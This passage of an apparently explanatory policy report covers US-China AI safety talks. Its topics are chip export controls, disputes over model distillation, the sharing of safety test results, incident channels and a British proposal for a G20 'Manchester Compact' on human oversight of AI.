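On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in other countries' data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's most advanced.

China has not bought many of those either. Bessent attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Trump had given a similar explanation in May, according to a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. If both governments continue on this course, China will depend less on foreign chips. The United States would then lose some of its leverage, and a future agreement on compute would need monitors inside Chinese chip factories.

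American officials can defend the controls as a safety measure, since a rival with fewer chips can do fewer large training runs, but Chinese officials have little reason to see them that way. Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. A Chinese official who heard this could reasonably conclude that the United States wanted to seek safety by staying ahead rather than by agreeing to joint restraint.

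Model copying is another source of distrust. On 8 September, two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as standard practice.

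This dispute could make it harder to cooperate on testing. Showing a model's answers is the most convincing way to explain a safety test, but a large set of them may help a rival train its own model. Officials could start by sharing the test questions and a description of the results, which would reveal less. But even the questions can be sensitive if they show how to look for a dangerous skill.

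The talks can also provide intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued the talks would give the United States insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument is a good way to win over sceptics in Washington, but it gives the Chinese side a reason to say less.

The biggest obstacle may be that each government thinks it can do well without an agreement. Trump has said that beating China matters most in AI, and in September he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead. China has been willing to go without the chips on offer, which suggests some confidence in its own industry. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS observed that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks, leaving the United States to propose much of it. They feared that competition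 would overshadow the dialogue unless both governments aligned their policies with their stated aims.

The talks can still be useful. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in September but valued the new working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. An incident channel requires only that both sides want to avoid an accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union were still competing at sea when they signed the naval agreement, and each wanted to avoid a war that began with a collision.

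### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants to use the position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

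Other countries could contribute what the two powers cannot easily provide themselves. In the case of the power cut, Singapore would have the records of the rented servers, and both sides might trust its account more than each other's. Countries with chip factories or large data centres could help monitor an agreement on compute. A wider group could also draft definitions, so that neither the United States nor China would have to accept its rival's.

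A shared record of incidents would be especially useful, because two governments may see too few accidents to recognise a pattern. Having 20 or more contributors would also make it harder to guess which country an anonymous report came from. The bilateral channel would still be better in an emergency, because two officials can act faster than a committee.

China may prefer to work through the United Nations. When asked in September whether the dialogue with the United States was enough to govern AI worldwide, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China wanted the UN to be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The UN would include the many countries outside the G20, but agreement would take longer. Britain could reduce the rivalry between the two forums by asking the G20 to settle a few technical rules and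 then opening them to every UN member.

Britain brought the United States and China together at its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where both signed a declaration that recognised the danger of catastrophic harm but created no binding duties. At the third summit in the series, held in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused.
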